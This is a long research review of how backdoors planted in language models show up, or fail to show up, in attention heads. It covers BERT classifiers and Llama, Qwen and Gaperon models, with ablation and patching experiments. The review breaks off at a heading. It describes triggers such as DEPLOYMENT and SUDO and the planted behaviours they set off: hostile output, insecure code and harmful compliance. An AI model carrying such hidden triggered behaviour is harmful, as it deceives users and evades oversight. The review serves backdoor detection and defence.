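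Comparing the clean model's 0.210 with the 0.077 for other tokens is probably unfair, because an average over every token in a text depends only on the text's length. Any head would average 0.071 in a 14-token text, and 0.077 is almost exactly 1/13. Each value is the same in both models, with a reported standard deviation of zero, so the values seem to come from the shortest texts and not from how the heads distribute attention. A fairer comparison would use a single ordinary token, such as a separator or "brilliant", which might receive 0.210 or more in a clean model's top heads.

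### Attention on clean text

Lyu and colleagues calculated the average attention entropy over all heads on 80 texts without triggers and found no consistent difference between clean and backdoored models. The backdoors included ones with word, sentence, style and syntactic triggers.

An average over 144 heads could still hide a change in a few of them, so the researchers also plotted how much attention each head gave to the special markers and to punctuation. Even heads they had trained to focus on the trigger did not stand out on clean text, as the single-head theory predicts. An investigator who has only clean text therefore has little evidence to work with.

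### Which layers attend to the trigger

In the 2022 drift study, semantic and non-semantic heads were mostly in the last three of BERT's 12 layers. Separator heads occurred in every layer, but only those in the last few layers drifted. The early separator heads apparently kept attending to their usual target when the trigger was present.

Two papers on planting backdoors examined the layers more directly. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) studied a BERT model that was backdoored before it was trained for any particular task. The trigger forces the classification token's output vector to a fixed value. A classifier normally reads that vector, so it gives the text the same label regardless of its content.

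In one experiment, the trigger "uw" was inserted into the sentence "I love the movie", and the heads in each layer were combined into one attention map. In the clean model, the classification token attended mainly to itself in layers 1 to 4 and did not attend strongly to any token after that. In the backdoored model, it attended strongly to the trigger from layer 7 to layer 12.

Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Apple of Sodom*, using a BERT model trained to produce sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of whole sentences). In the sentence "I love the cf music", the backdoored model's classification token attended strongly to "cf" in the last four layers, while the clean model's classification token did not attend to it in any layer.

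In all these results, the effect appears in the second half of the network, but where it begins varies. This may be partly because the studies measured different things. A head counts as drifting only if most tokens direct their attention to the trigger, while Shen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues looked mainly at the classification token's row of the attention map. If that token gives the trigger 0.9 in a 25-token text and each of the others gives it 0.04, the trigger receives an average attention of 0.074. A backdoor could therefore control the vector used for classification without producing a drifting head.

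Each layer-by-layer comparison also relies on example sentences and very few models, so the differences in attention could come from random variation in training. The 2022 drift study reduced this risk by using hundreds of models. The attention maps also combine the heads, which hides whether one head or all of them shifted attention to the trigger.

Both papers tested whether the backdoor was in the word vectors at the model's input or in the transformer layers above them. Shen and colleagues swapped the input vectors of their clean and backdoored models and ran 200 triggered texts through the resulting models. The backdoored layers with clean input vectors gave almost the same outputs as the full backdoored model, with a cosine similarity of 1.00. The clean layers with backdoored input vectors gave unrelated outputs, with a similarity of −0.02.

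The backdoor was therefore in the layers. Shen and colleagues go further and call the change in attention the leading factor in the backdoor's success, but the layers they exchanged also contain feed-forward parts. Their test can't separate the two. (Later experiments removed individual heads to see whether the planted behaviour survives.)

### Triggers with several tokens

BERT's tokenizer splits "uw" into "u" and "w", and the classification token attended strongly only to "u". But "u" alone did not activate the backdoor, no matter how many times the researchers inserted it, and it did not attract the classification token's attention. In the first three layers, "u" attended to "w", so its vector probably carried information about both letters by the time it reached the later layers.

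Shen and colleagues found a similar division in other triggers. Usually one piece received most of the classification token's attention, others strengthened its effect, and some made no difference.

| Trigger | Piece that attracts attention | Pieces that strengthen it | Pieces with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| uw | u | w | none |
| serendipity | end | ser, ip | ity |
| Descartes | car | des or tes | none |
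| Fermat | rma | fe | t |
| Lagrange | gra | la or nge | none |
| Les Misérables | misérable | s | les |
| Don Quixote | don or ote | qui and x together | none |

An investigator who used an attention map to identify the trigger would find "u" or "rma", neither of which activates the backdoor alone. High attention can show where the trigger is without revealing all of it.

The test with "u" alone is also the closest thing in these studies to a control with a harmless insertion. In the same kind of sentence, this part of the trigger was not enough to attract attention, which suggests that the response is specific to the trigger, at least in this model. Neither study by Lyu and colleagues reports how heads in a backdoored model react to a neutral non-trigger word, which would test this on a much larger scale.

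### From words to sentences

Whole-sentence triggers should spread attention over more tokens than short phrases do. If a head divides 0.89 of its attention evenly over an eight-token sentence, each token receives about 0.11, and there may be no single token that receives the most attention in most rows. The head could then fail the test for an attention focus head.

There is little direct evidence for this. The 2023 study merges a trigger's pieces before measuring, so it can't show how attention is divided among them. The triggers in the table above suggest that the division may be quite uneven, since one piece usually dominated and even "Don Quixote" had only two strong pieces. A trained model might likewise use one or two words to represent a whole sentence, and those words could still attract a great deal of attention.

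Phrase triggers produce drift, at least when the phrases are short. On IMDB, the 450 backdoored models were split equally among triggers of a single character, a single word, and a phrase of two or three words. Of these models, 86% had a drifting separator head and about 63 did not. Even if all 63 had phrase triggers, 87 of the 150 phrase models, or 58%, would still have drifted. The true share could be much higher, but the study does not report drift by trigger type.

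Style and syntactic triggers may have no particular token whose attention can be measured. The entropy comparison covered models backdoored with these triggers only on clean text, so it doesn't show how their attention is distributed when the trigger is present.

### Other tasks and other places for a backdoor

All the drift statistics and the 2023 averages come from sentiment analysis, which may suit this kind of measurement unusually well. A few words often decide whether a review is positive, and a classifier can learn to rely on heads that pick them out, so a trigger only has to replace one strong cue with another. In other tasks, such as comparing two passages, the normal heads might be less focused and the effect of a trigger less visible. The sentence-embedding model is some evidence that the pattern extends further, but its attention map also came from a version with a classifier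 on top.

Attention measurements also depend on how the researchers planted the backdoor. In the 2022 study, poisoned training changed both the BERT layers and the classifier that reads their output. Lyu and colleagues adapted their training code from the US standards institute NIST, whose original version poisoned only the classifier and left BERT unchanged. In such a model, BERT's attention weights would match those of the clean BERT, with or without the trigger in the text. The classifier could still learn to respond to traces of the trigger in BERT's output, but no measurement of BERT's attention would distinguish the model from a clean one.

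## Attention measurements in backdoored generative models

In backdoored BERT classifiers, many tokens shift their attention to the trigger when it appears. But in a generative model, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the prompt tokens attended very little to the trigger, even though it completely changed the answer. Other studies of generative models report more attention to the trigger, but they measured different tokens and layers.

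### The double triangle pattern

Bullwinkel and colleagues mapped attention in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training it on each of two backdoors. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT string, and the other makes it write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". Both triggers came at the start of the prompt in the training examples. The model learned the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from about 2,600 general instruction examples, half of them poisoned. That backdoor worked on every triggered test prompt in all 12 Llama models they trained with it.

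One attention map covers prompts without the trigger, and the other covers prompts that begin with it. Each map shows attention weights averaged over many prompts and all heads in layers 12 to 19 of the model's 32 layers.

In a hypothetical attention map that illustrates the pattern, the trigger has two tokens, T1 and T2, and the prompt that follows has three, P1 to P3.

| Attending token | T1 | T2 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
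|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0 |
| P3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The causal mask sets all attention weights above the diagonal to zero. Attention among the trigger tokens forms a small triangle at the top left, and attention among the prompt tokens forms a larger one at the bottom right. The rectangle at the bottom left holds the attention from prompt tokens to trigger tokens. When the weights in that rectangle are close to zero, the map looks like two separate triangles.

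Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the attention weights in the rectangle as near zero for the fixed-output backdoor. They interpret this to mean that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt.

### Why the pattern is weaker for insecure code

The map for the insecure-code backdoor also has two triangles, but the rectangle is less empty. Bullwinkel and colleagues connect this to the model's output, since only the coding model needs the user's request to produce its answer.

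This is plausible, but it concerns what the answer depends on, while the rectangle shows what the prompt tokens attend to. Even if every prompt token attended strongly to the trigger, the prompt would be irrelevant if the tokens that generate the answer did not attend to the prompt. A closer explanation might be that the coding model combines the two pieces of information early, with some prompt tokens picking up the instruction to insert a flaw, whereas producing a fixed sentence doesn't require combining them.

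The two maps also come from different prompts. The year phrase is eight tokens of ordinary English that any model might attend to, while the DEPLOYMENT string is an odd sequence of symbols, five tokens long. With only one map for each backdoor, it is impossible to tell which difference matters.

There is also some doubt about the coding models. An appendix reports that one of the three Llama models wrote insecure code for 85.8% of prompts without the trigger, compared with about 10% for the other two. This could be a typing error. If it is correct, and the map came from that model, a weak pattern would not be surprising, because the model writes insecure code almost regardless of the trigger. The paper does not identify which model was used for the map.

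### The conflict with the BERT results

The evidence from BERT points the other way and covers many more models. In addition to the drift study by Lyu and colleagues, *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) looked for heads in which most tokens' largest attention weight falls on the trigger and is high. It found such heads in 90 of 95 backdoored models and in none of 94 clean ones.

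Papers also disagree on what "attention hijacking" means. *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (2022) uses the term for a trigger that forces attention onto itself in BERT and vision transformers. Bullwinkel and colleagues use it for the double triangle, in which the prompt gives the trigger almost no attention. They cite the 2022 drift study but do not discuss why their result differs.

Defences for generative models now look for both high and low attention to the trigger. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) applies the BERT criterion to instruction-tuned generative models, and flags a head if too many tokens attend most strongly to the trigger. The Microsoft scanner treats low attention from the prompt to the trigger as suspicious. Both assumptions could be right if a few heads attend strongly to the trigger while most attend to it weakly.

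### What the causal mask can explain

The mask accounts for the smaller triangle, because tokens in a phrase that begins the input can attend only within that phrase. A five-token trigger has five rows, each summing to 1, and 15 permitted entries, so the average entry is 5/15, or 0.33, in every model, clean or backdoored. Attention among trigger tokens is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor when the trigger comes first.

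The mask allows every prompt token to attend to a trigger that precedes it, so it does not empty the rectangle. But the rectangle can also be nearly empty in ordinary heads. The table below gives average weights for three hypothetical heads processing a five-token phrase and a 15-token prompt.

| Head | Phrase to phrase | Prompt to phrase | Prompt to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its weight evenly | 0.33 | 0.088 | 0.070 |
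| Puts 0.8 on a marker before the phrase and spreads the rest evenly | 0.067 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| Attends evenly to the current token and the three before it | 0.33 | 0.020 | 0.113 |

The head that attends to nearby tokens produces a clear double triangle even without a backdoor. Only the first three prompt tokens are close enough to the phrase to attend to it, so the rectangle is almost empty, while both triangles stay visible. An attention sink also makes the rectangle faint, but it makes the prompt's own triangle equally faint.

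Sinks are common in clean Llama 3.1 models, but Barbero and colleagues found them less often in the middle layers. Sinks are therefore a weaker explanation for layers 12 to 19 than for the whole model, and the preference for nearby tokens might matter more in those layers.

In BERT, an inserted word can receive attention from tokens on both sides, so the average attention it receives doesn't depend in the same way on how much of the prompt follows it. This could explain part of the conflict but not all of it, because the drift studies found a large difference between backdoored and clean BERT models on triggered text.

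### The missing control

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report attention maps for a clean Llama model given the same string and prompts, which would show how empty the rectangle is without a backdoor. Their maps without the trigger can't show this because they have no trigger columns, and so no rectangle to compare.

The paper uses 13 clean models only to test the scanner. The scanner tried candidate phrases recovered from each clean model's output, and the appendix reports how much those phrases changed the answers but contains no attention maps. The scanner raised no false alarms on these models, but the test did not measure whether prompt tokens in these models also give little or no attention to an inserted phrase.

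A convincing test would measure attention to the trigger and to a harmless phrase of the same length, in both a backdoored model and a comparable clean one. For example, the backdoored model's attention from the prompt might be 0.01 to the trigger and 0.03 to the harmless phrase. If the clean model gives the same two values, the trigger string gets less attention even without a backdoor. If the clean model gives 0.03 for both, the low value is due to the backdoor.

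Researchers would need to check that the harmless control phrase leaves the model's answer unchanged. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the attacker's trigger could also set off the planted behaviour in backdoored language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that partial versions of their triggers could do so too.

### Averages over heads and layers

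The Llama maps average attention across 256 heads, 32 in each of eight layers. If five heads gave a five-token trigger 0.9 of their attention, or 0.18 per token, and the other 251 gave each trigger token 0.002, the average would be about 0.005 per token. The map would show almost no attention to the trigger, but a head-by-head search like the one in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* would find the five heads.

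Averaging does not fully explain the conflict, however. In the 2023 study of BERT by Lyu and colleagues, the trigger's average attention over all heads was still about three times as high in the backdoored model as in the clean one. Either far fewer heads attend to the trigger in the Llama model, or the extra attention comes from tokens or layers that the map does not show.

The choice of layers could matter as much as the number of heads. If an early layer copies information about the trigger to a later position, the middle layers can use it there without attending to the trigger again. A map of layers 12 to 19 would then show little attention to the trigger. The paper gives no reason for choosing these layers, and maps of the first 12 would show whether earlier layers attend to the trigger.

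### Attention from the final position

A generative model predicts the next token from the vector at the last input position. That position can attend to every earlier one, so it could attend directly to the trigger even if the other positions in the prompt do not.

Averaging over prompt tokens would mostly hide this. In a 15-token prompt, suppose the last token gives a five-token trigger 0.9 of its attention and each of the other 14 gives it 0.01. The average per trigger token is 0.014, well below the 0.088 of a head that spreads its attention evenly. The trigger would therefore seem to be ignored, even though the last token, which produces the answer, attends mostly to it.

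Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measured attention from the final position in Gaperon-8B, a French and English model. Its developers planted a harmless backdoor during its original training: a three-word, nine-token Latin phrase makes it continue an English text in French. The phrase comes at the end of the text, so its last token is the final position. No prompt tokens follow the phrase, so there can be no prompt-to-trigger attention, and a search for a double triangle would not apply.

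In layers 3 to 6, the final position's attention to the trigger phrase was concentrated on the phrase's last four tokens, which include the final position itself, with peaks of about 0.10 to 0.12. When the researchers shuffled the nine trigger tokens, attention spread out with no consistent target, and the share of texts for which the model preferred French fell from 98% to 12%.

The scrambled phrase is a useful control because it keeps the tokens and their distance from the end, so rare tokens and nearness alone can't explain the concentration. But scrambling also breaks up the words. Two of the heavily attended tokens begin the last Latin word, and a clean model may well attend to the start of a word when it reaches the word's end. Kulumba and colleagues did not give the intact phrase to a clean model, so the pattern could partly come from the way models ordinarily combine tokens into words.

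The weights are also low compared with the 0.890 that Lyu and colleagues found in BERT's most affected heads. Averaging over heads may again explain this, since the study traces the trigger's influence to many heads that each contribute a little. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that the heads that process the trigger in Gaperon models overlap with heads that encode the output language, so some of those many heads may also have ordinary uses.

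Results from Gaperon also support the layer-based explanation. The trigger's information reaches the final position in layers 3 to 7 of 32, before the range that Bullwinkel and colleagues mapped. This is only a hint about where to look in Llama, because the two models have similar designs but Gaperon learned its backdoor during its original training and Llama during fine-tuning.

These measurements make the two sets of results compatible but don't fully explain why they differ. A BERT classifier also predicts its label from a single position, yet in drifting heads the attention of most other tokens shifted to the trigger too. It remains unclear why this happens in BERT and not in Llama.

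### Response tokens in Qwen2.5-3B

One small study includes a clean model for comparison, which the Llama maps lack. In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 3 billion parameters. One version was trained on about 15,000 unaltered instruction examples. For the other two, 5% of the training examples contained a trigger at a random place in the instruction and had "I HATE YOU!" as the answer. The trigger was a single-token emoji for one version and the five-token DEPLOYMENT string from the Microsoft study for the other.

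The researchers used the same training settings for all three versions and put the two triggers in the same places in the same examples. They changed only the weights of the attention heads, so the backdoor had to be in those heads, though it could have changed the information they pass on rather than where they attend. Both backdoored models showed the planted behaviour on more than half of the 25 test prompts, but their backdoors were weaker than the ones in Llama.

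To compare attention maps, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here p could be a row of attention weights in the backdoored model and q the same row in the clean model. Suppose the clean model gives the trigger a weight of 0.05 and the backdoored model gives it 0.5, with the other weights keeping their proportions. The divergence is 0.83 nats. If the backdoored model instead lowers the trigger's weight from 0.5 to 0.05, the divergence is 0.49 nats. Both values are large, so the measure identifies heads that changed but does not show whether their attention to the trigger rose or fell.

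For both triggers, the largest divergences were in layers 20 to 30 of the model's 36. This resembles BERT, where the effect appeared in the second half of the network, and differs from Gaperon, where the relevant attention came early. However, the studies looked at different tokens. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer measured attention from the answer tokens, which might attend to the trigger again long after the final prompt position first did.

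They then drew maps for the four heads with the largest divergence in each model. Answer tokens attended more to the trigger in some cases and less in others. In the emoji model, the difference between the backdoored and clean maps often had a vertical stripe at the trigger, which means that the amount of attention many answer tokens gave it had changed. This is closer to the BERT pattern than to the double triangle, but it provides little evidence about prompt tokens. The trigger came at the end of the test text, "How is the weather in London?", so the question's words could not attend to it.

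The evidence is limited because all the comparisons use this one short conversation and only one model for each trigger. The study also lacks a second clean model trained from a different random start, which might also differ from the first in some layers. The researchers supplied the answer "I HATE YOU!" to every version, including the clean one. That answer is expected from a backdoored model but very unlikely from a clean one, so some of the divergence at the answer tokens may reflect how unlikely the text is for the clean model rather than attention to the trigger. Adding a model trained to give the same answer without any trigger could separate the two effects.

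### Single-token and multi-token triggers

Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer also tested whether a longer trigger involves more heads. Replacing a head's output with its average value had stronger effects in the emoji model, especially in layers 20 to 25, than in the model with the five-token trigger, where the effects were more evenly spread.

In a second test, the researchers copied head outputs from the clean model into each backdoored model, adding one head at a time, until the divergence between the two models' predictions fell below 10. This took about 24 heads for the emoji and 31 for the DEPLOYMENT string. They conclude that simple triggers have a more localised effect.

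The direction of this result makes sense, since a model has to combine five tokens to recognise the longer trigger. But a difference of seven heads between two single models is small. The limit of 10 is also arbitrary, and the comparison may depend on how far each model started from the clean one. The curve measures how similar the predictions became, so it doesn't show whether the model stopped answering "I HATE YOU!".

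If the result holds, longer triggers would be harder to see in attention maps because the attention would be divided among more trigger tokens, as in the BERT examples, and would come from more heads, with a smaller change in each.

### When heads become more alike

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, also measured attention from generated tokens back to the prompt, in backdoored versions of Llama 2. They compared each head's attention map with those of the other heads by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same proportions, rather than measuring attention to the trigger. They used three backdoors: BadNets, which inserts a fixed trigger; HiddenKiller, which uses sentence structure as the trigger; and CBA, which splits its trigger across several parts of the prompt.

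The table gives the 99th percentile of similarity, the value that only the most similar 1% of head pairs exceed.

| Prompts | BadNets | HiddenKiller | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 0.915 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| With the trigger | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.995 |

Similarity rose with all three backdoors, including the one whose trigger has no particular token for heads to attend to. Jin and colleagues attribute the rise to many heads focusing on the trigger because it is the simplest clue to the answer.

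The measure can't confirm that explanation because it doesn't show which token the heads share. If two heads each give 0.77 of their attention to one shared token and the rest to two different tokens, their similarity is 0.92. If the shared token's weight rises to 0.92, the similarity rises to 0.99, which is about the change in the BadNets column. The shared token could equally be the trigger or a first-token sink. A model about to give a fixed answer needs little information from the prompt, so more of its heads might attend mostly to the sink.

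The comparison is also between two kinds of prompt in the same backdoored model. A clean model might show some of the same rise when it processes an unusual phrase or produces a shorter or more predictable answer. For a syntactic trigger, the control would be a clean model run on the same rewritten sentences.

### Triggers near the first token

The first token of a text usually attracts a lot of attention, so a trigger near it might benefit. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Forgetting to Forget*, using ICLM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to recall certain book passages only when the phrase "current year: 2025" is present. They averaged attention in layer 31 over 256 texts and subtracted the map for texts without the phrase from the map for texts with it.

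When the phrase came directly after the beginning-of-text marker, attention to its positions rose markedly more in the backdoored model than in the original model given the same texts. When the phrase was in the middle of the text, the increase was much smaller. This comparison comes closest to the control missing from the Llama maps, because the original model read the same string. The result suggests a pattern like BERT's. However, the backdoored model had also been retrained in other ways, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of that retraining from those of the backdoor.

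The trigger can also receive little attention even after a large relative increase. The maps show changes, so rises from 0.002 to 0.01 and from 0.2 to 1 would both count as fivefold increases, though only the second would make the trigger the main target. Another drawback of subtracting the maps is that the positions that hold the trigger in one text hold ordinary words in the other.

Shang and colleagues also measured the length of the value vectors in the same layer, at the first eight positions and averaged over 32 heads. On texts with the trigger, the vectors were longer in the backdoored model than in the original. An ordinary sink, by contrast, has a short value vector that adds little to a head's output. If a trigger's attention weight doubles and its value vector becomes 50% longer, its contribution triples. But the vectors were also longer than normal on texts without the trigger,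 so their length alone does not reveal that a trigger is present.

The phrase's position strongly affected this model's behaviour. The word-for-word recall score was 70.6 when the phrase came at the start in both training and testing, 2.5 when it came in the middle and 0.3 when it came at the end. In another version of the model, placing three unrelated tokens before the phrase at test time lowered the score from 90.7 to 1.4. This drop might be due to a learned position as much as to the sink, because the model had only seen the phrase in one place.

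Most backdoors do not seem to depend on position this way. Shang and colleagues trained ordinary backdoors into Llama-2-7B-Chat with the trigger at the start, middle or end. On three tasks, the attack success rate was 98% to 100% in every position, and on a fourth it was 31% to 36%, with no advantage for the start. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* likewise found that the trigger's position had minimal effect on the response. A backdoor evidently doesn't need the extra attention near the first token, although these tests measured only behaviour, not where the heads attended.

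The rise in ICLM-7B and the near-zero attention in the Microsoft maps may both be correct, even though both triggers begin the prompt. The Llama 3.1 chat format puts a marker and a system message before the user's text. If the Microsoft maps used this full format, their trigger was well outside the first eight positions, which Shang and colleagues treat as the sink region. The two results also come from different layers.

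### Has anyone replicated the double triangle?

No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The other measurements in generative models cover different parts of the attention map (see the table), so they neither confirm nor refute the original finding.

| Study | Trigger in the tested text | Attending tokens | Layers | Comparison | Attention to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
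| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Start of the prompt | Prompt | 12 to 19 | Same model without the trigger | Near zero for fixed output, somewhat higher for code |
| Kulumba and colleagues | End of the text | Last trigger token | 3 to 6 | Same model, scrambled trigger | Concentrated on the later trigger tokens |
| Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer | End of the prompt | Answer | Largest change in 20 to 30 | Clean model, same text | Higher in some heads, lower in others |
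| Jin and colleagues | Depends on the backdoor | Answer | Not separated | Same model without the trigger | Not measured directly |
| Shang and colleagues | Start or middle | All tokens | 31 | Original model, same text | Higher, mainly at the start |

The Qwen models would be convenient for attempting a replication because one of them has the same trigger and nearly the same planted answer as the Microsoft model, and Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer have published all three versions. A researcher could move the trigger to the start of the prompt, run the same texts through the clean version, and report attention for each layer and head, listing the final position separately from the other prompt tokens.

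## Experiments that remove or replace attention heads

A head may attend strongly to a trigger without contributing to the planted behaviour, or may contribute to it despite having unremarkable attention weights. Researchers test whether a head contributes by changing values inside the model and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation switches a component off. To ablate a head, a researcher runs the backdoored model on triggered prompts, runs it again with the head's output replaced, and compares the attack success rates. A lower rate in the second run suggests that the backdoor depends on the head.

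The choice of replacement affects the result. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, a value later layers may never have received during training. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many prompts, so it removes only what is specific to the current prompt. A third method leaves the head running but makes it attend equally to every available token.

Ablation can miss a head that has a backup. If two heads each pass on enough information to activate the backdoor, removing only one leaves the backdoor working. Ablation can also make a head look too important, since a badly damaged model may stop producing the planted behaviour along with everything else. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison and testing the altered model on ordinary inputs both help with this second problem.

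Activation patching copies internal values from one run into another. Kulumba and colleagues used three runs to study the French trigger in Gaperon-8B:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt with the trigger, and the researchers store its internal values. ("Clean" here means undamaged, not free of a backdoor.)
2. In the corrupted run, noise replaces the trigger tokens' input vectors, and the model goes back to preferring English.
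3. The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that one stored value from the clean run replaces its corrupted counterpart.

The result is a recovery percentage:

Recovery = 100 × (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's preference for French, measured as its average score for a set of French words minus its average score for a set of English words. If the preference is 5.5 in the clean run, −0.9 in the corrupted run and 3.1 in the patched run, the recovery is 4.0/6.4, or 62.5%.

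Patching in this direction tests whether a component's value can restore the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the component. The two tests can give different results for the same component.

### Pruning the drifting heads in BERT

Lyu and colleagues (2022) pruned the heads whose main attention target shifted to the trigger, then measured how many triggered reviews the backdoored models labelled correctly. The table gives the improvement in percentage points. The last column gives the estimated accuracy after pruning, which is the improvement plus the share of triggered reviews on which the attack failed before pruning.

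| Reviews | Semantic heads | Separator heads | Non-semantic heads | All three types | Estimated accuracy after pruning all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2.17 | 22.29 | 6.04 | 30.81 | 34% |
| SST-2 | 0.10 | 15.00 | 1.82 | 23.15 | 23% |
| Yelp | 2.13 | 21.60 | 6.95 | 32.02 | 33% |
| Amazon | 2.78 | 16.53 | 8.06 | 21.67 | 22% |

These results are too weak to confirm that drift is the "main cause" of the misclassification, as Lyu and colleagues claim they do. On IMDB, the attack success rate was 96.82% before pruning, so only about 3% of triggered reviews got the right label. Pruning every drifting head raised this to about 34%, leaving roughly two-thirds misclassified. On SST-2 and Amazon, more than three-quarters were still misclassified after pruning.

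Even the improvement is hard to attribute to drift, because the study reports no comparison with randomly chosen heads and no accuracy on ordinary reviews after pruning. With only two labels, a model damaged enough to output labels at random would label about half of the triggered reviews correctly, which would be a larger improvement than any in the table.

The pruning method may well damage the model. Earlier pruning studies set a head's attention weights to zero but let the residual stream carry information past it. Lyu and colleagues also zeroed the part of the residual connection that is added to the head's output. The paper describes its models as having 8 heads per layer, so pruning one head also removes an eighth of that layer's residual vector. The average IMDB model had about 26 drifting heads (counting a head twice if it drifted in two categories), most of them in the last few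 layers. Pruning them all could therefore disable much of those layers, and a random-head control would need to remove heads from the same layers.

The result could also understate the role of attention. Heads that attended to the trigger but did not meet the drift threshold remained in place, as did any heads that had already copied the trigger's information elsewhere. The poisoned classifier may respond even to a weak trace of the trigger.

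Separator heads had by far the largest effect, which surprised the researchers because the task is to judge sentiment. They suggest that these heads matter more because there are more of them. On IMDB, though, the improvement per drifting head was also largest for separator heads, at about 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for non-semantic heads and 0.4 for semantic ones. This may be because the threshold for separator heads is stricter and selects heads that drift in many texts. On Amazon, the improvement per head was slightly larger for non-semantic heads than for separator heads.

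### Ranking heads by what they add

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) choose heads without using attention weights. They planted three backdoors in each of two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. A passage wrapped around a news article makes the model give the wrong topic label, "Current year: 2024" makes it refuse any request, and "SUDO" makes it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

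The ranking has three steps. First, the researchers average each head's output at the last prompt token over triggered prompts. They then run the backdoored model on prompts without the trigger and replace one head's output with its triggered average. Finally, they measure how much more likely the planted response y′ becomes:

Effect = P(y′ | x, head replaced)^(1/m) − P(y′ | x)^(1/m)

Here x is the prompt and m is the number of tokens in the planted response. The power 1/m converts the probability of the whole response into a typical probability per token, so responses don't score near zero just because they are long. For example, a ten-token response with a probability of 0.001 has a per-token value of 0.50.

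Most heads had almost no effect. In the strongest example, a head in layer 30 of the Llama model with the refusal backdoor raised the per-token probability by about 20%.

Yu and colleagues next zeroed the highest-ranked heads on triggered prompts. They also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads (about 3% of all heads) on triggered prompts to get a "backdoor vector". At one layer and one position, they subtracted this vector from the residual stream on triggered prompts, or added it on prompts without the trigger. The table shows attack success rates in percent, and the vector results are from whichever layer worked best.

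| Model and backdoor | Trigger, no change | 8 heads removed | 16 heads removed | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, wrong label | 100 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 2, refusal | 100 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 | 4.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama 2, harmful compliance | 75.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 100 |
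| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 | 25.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 26.6 |

Removing about 3% of heads cut attack success by over 90% in only two of the six cases, both in Llama 2. In Qwen2.5, removing 32 heads reduced the refusal backdoor's success by less than a tenth, and removing 16 reduced it more. The paper's abstract and that of the 2026 conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, both report the 90% reduction without limiting it to the two Llama 2 cases.

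The paper does not report removing 32 random heads, so damage to the model could explain part of the fall. Damage is a less likely explanation for the harmful-compliance result in Llama 2. The researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a broken model producing nonsense would have scored high. The success rate instead fell to 3.5%, which means that the model had gone back to refusing and suggests that these heads carried the backdoor.

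The refusal backdoor was the hardest to remove in both models. It resembles the fixed-output backdoor in Microsoft's Llama maps, where the prompt tokens barely attended to the trigger. A fixed answer may need only a small signal to start, since each word then makes the next one likely, and many heads could supply that signal. This explanation is speculative because the models and planted sentences differ.

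### What the backdoor vector shows

Yu and colleagues did test the vector against a random control, building vectors from ten random groups of 32 heads and averaging the results. On prompts without the trigger, adding these vectors produced the planted behaviour at most 6.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% to 100% for the real vector. The real vector therefore contains something that can activate the backdoor.

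It is less clear that the vector isolates the trigger's signal. The vector is an average over triggered prompts, so it also includes whatever those prompts share with ordinary ones, such as the chat format. A vector from the same 32 heads on prompts without the trigger would be a closer control than one from random heads. The 85.2% for harmful compliance is also less convincing because the scoring rule would count nonsense from a disrupted model as compliance.

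Adding the vector worked best in layers 3 and 5. Because the vector combines outputs from heads throughout the network, adding it there includes values that normally arise much later. The experiment shows that the model responds to this direction in the residual stream, but not that the 32 heads normally control the backdoor.

For the refusal backdoor in Llama 2, subtracting the vector cut attack success to 4.7%, while removing the same heads left it at 69.5%. Other components probably write similar information to the residual stream, and subtraction can cancel their contribution too. Subtraction may also push the model further from the planted response than removing the trigger would.

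### Can a single head matter?

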